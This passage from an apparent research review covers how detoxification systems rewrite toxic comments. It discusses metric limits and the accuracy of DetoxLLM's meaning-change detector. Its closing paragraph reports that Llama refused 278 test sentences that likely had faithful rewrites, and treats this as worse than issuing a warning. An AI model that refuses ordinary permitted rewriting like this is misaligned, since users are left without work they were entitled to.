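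Fluency was 5 to 8 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this drop may be harmless, since a rewrite that keeps the wording of an ungrammatical post also keeps its errors, and the human rewrites scored no higher than the λ = 5 version. Yu and colleagues also collected no human ratings, which is a more serious limitation. They trained the model to raise one embedding similarity score and tested it with another, and both may miss a wrong name. The model's rewrites scored higher on similarity than the human rewrites, but this doesn't show that they were more faithful.

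### Flagging texts with no faithful rewrite

None of these methods can preserve the content of a comment that is nothing but an insult. For such inputs, a system can decline to rewrite or warn the user that the meaning has changed. AMEND declines when every candidate falls below its minimums. DetoxLLM always produces a non-toxic text, then a separate detector compares it with the original and triggers a warning if the meanings differ.

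The detector is a small BERT classifier trained on ChatGPT's judgements of whether two texts mean the same thing. Khondaker and colleagues tested it on human rewrites from ParaDetox, which should pass, and on DetoxLLM's rewrites of texts that people had been unable to detoxify, which should trigger a warning. It was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the best detector trained on ordinary paraphrases. But because people wrote all the faithful rewrites and a model wrote all the others, the detector may have learned to recognise the model's style as well as changes of meaning.

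Even if the figure is right, many of the detector's warnings could be false. Suppose one rewrite in ten changes the meaning, and the detector is equally accurate on rewrites that do and rewrites that don't. Of 1,000 rewrites, it would correctly flag 83 of the 100 that change the meaning and wrongly flag 156 of the 900 that don't, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. If half of the rewrites changed the meaning, as might happen with highly abusive comments, 83% of the warnings would be right.

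A warning lets the user or a moderator decide whether to post the rewrite, revise it or drop the message, although it doesn't preserve any content. This is more useful than a general refusal. Most of the 278 sentences that Llama refused probably had a faithful rewrite, since the ParaDetox test set contains only sentences that people had managed to detoxify.
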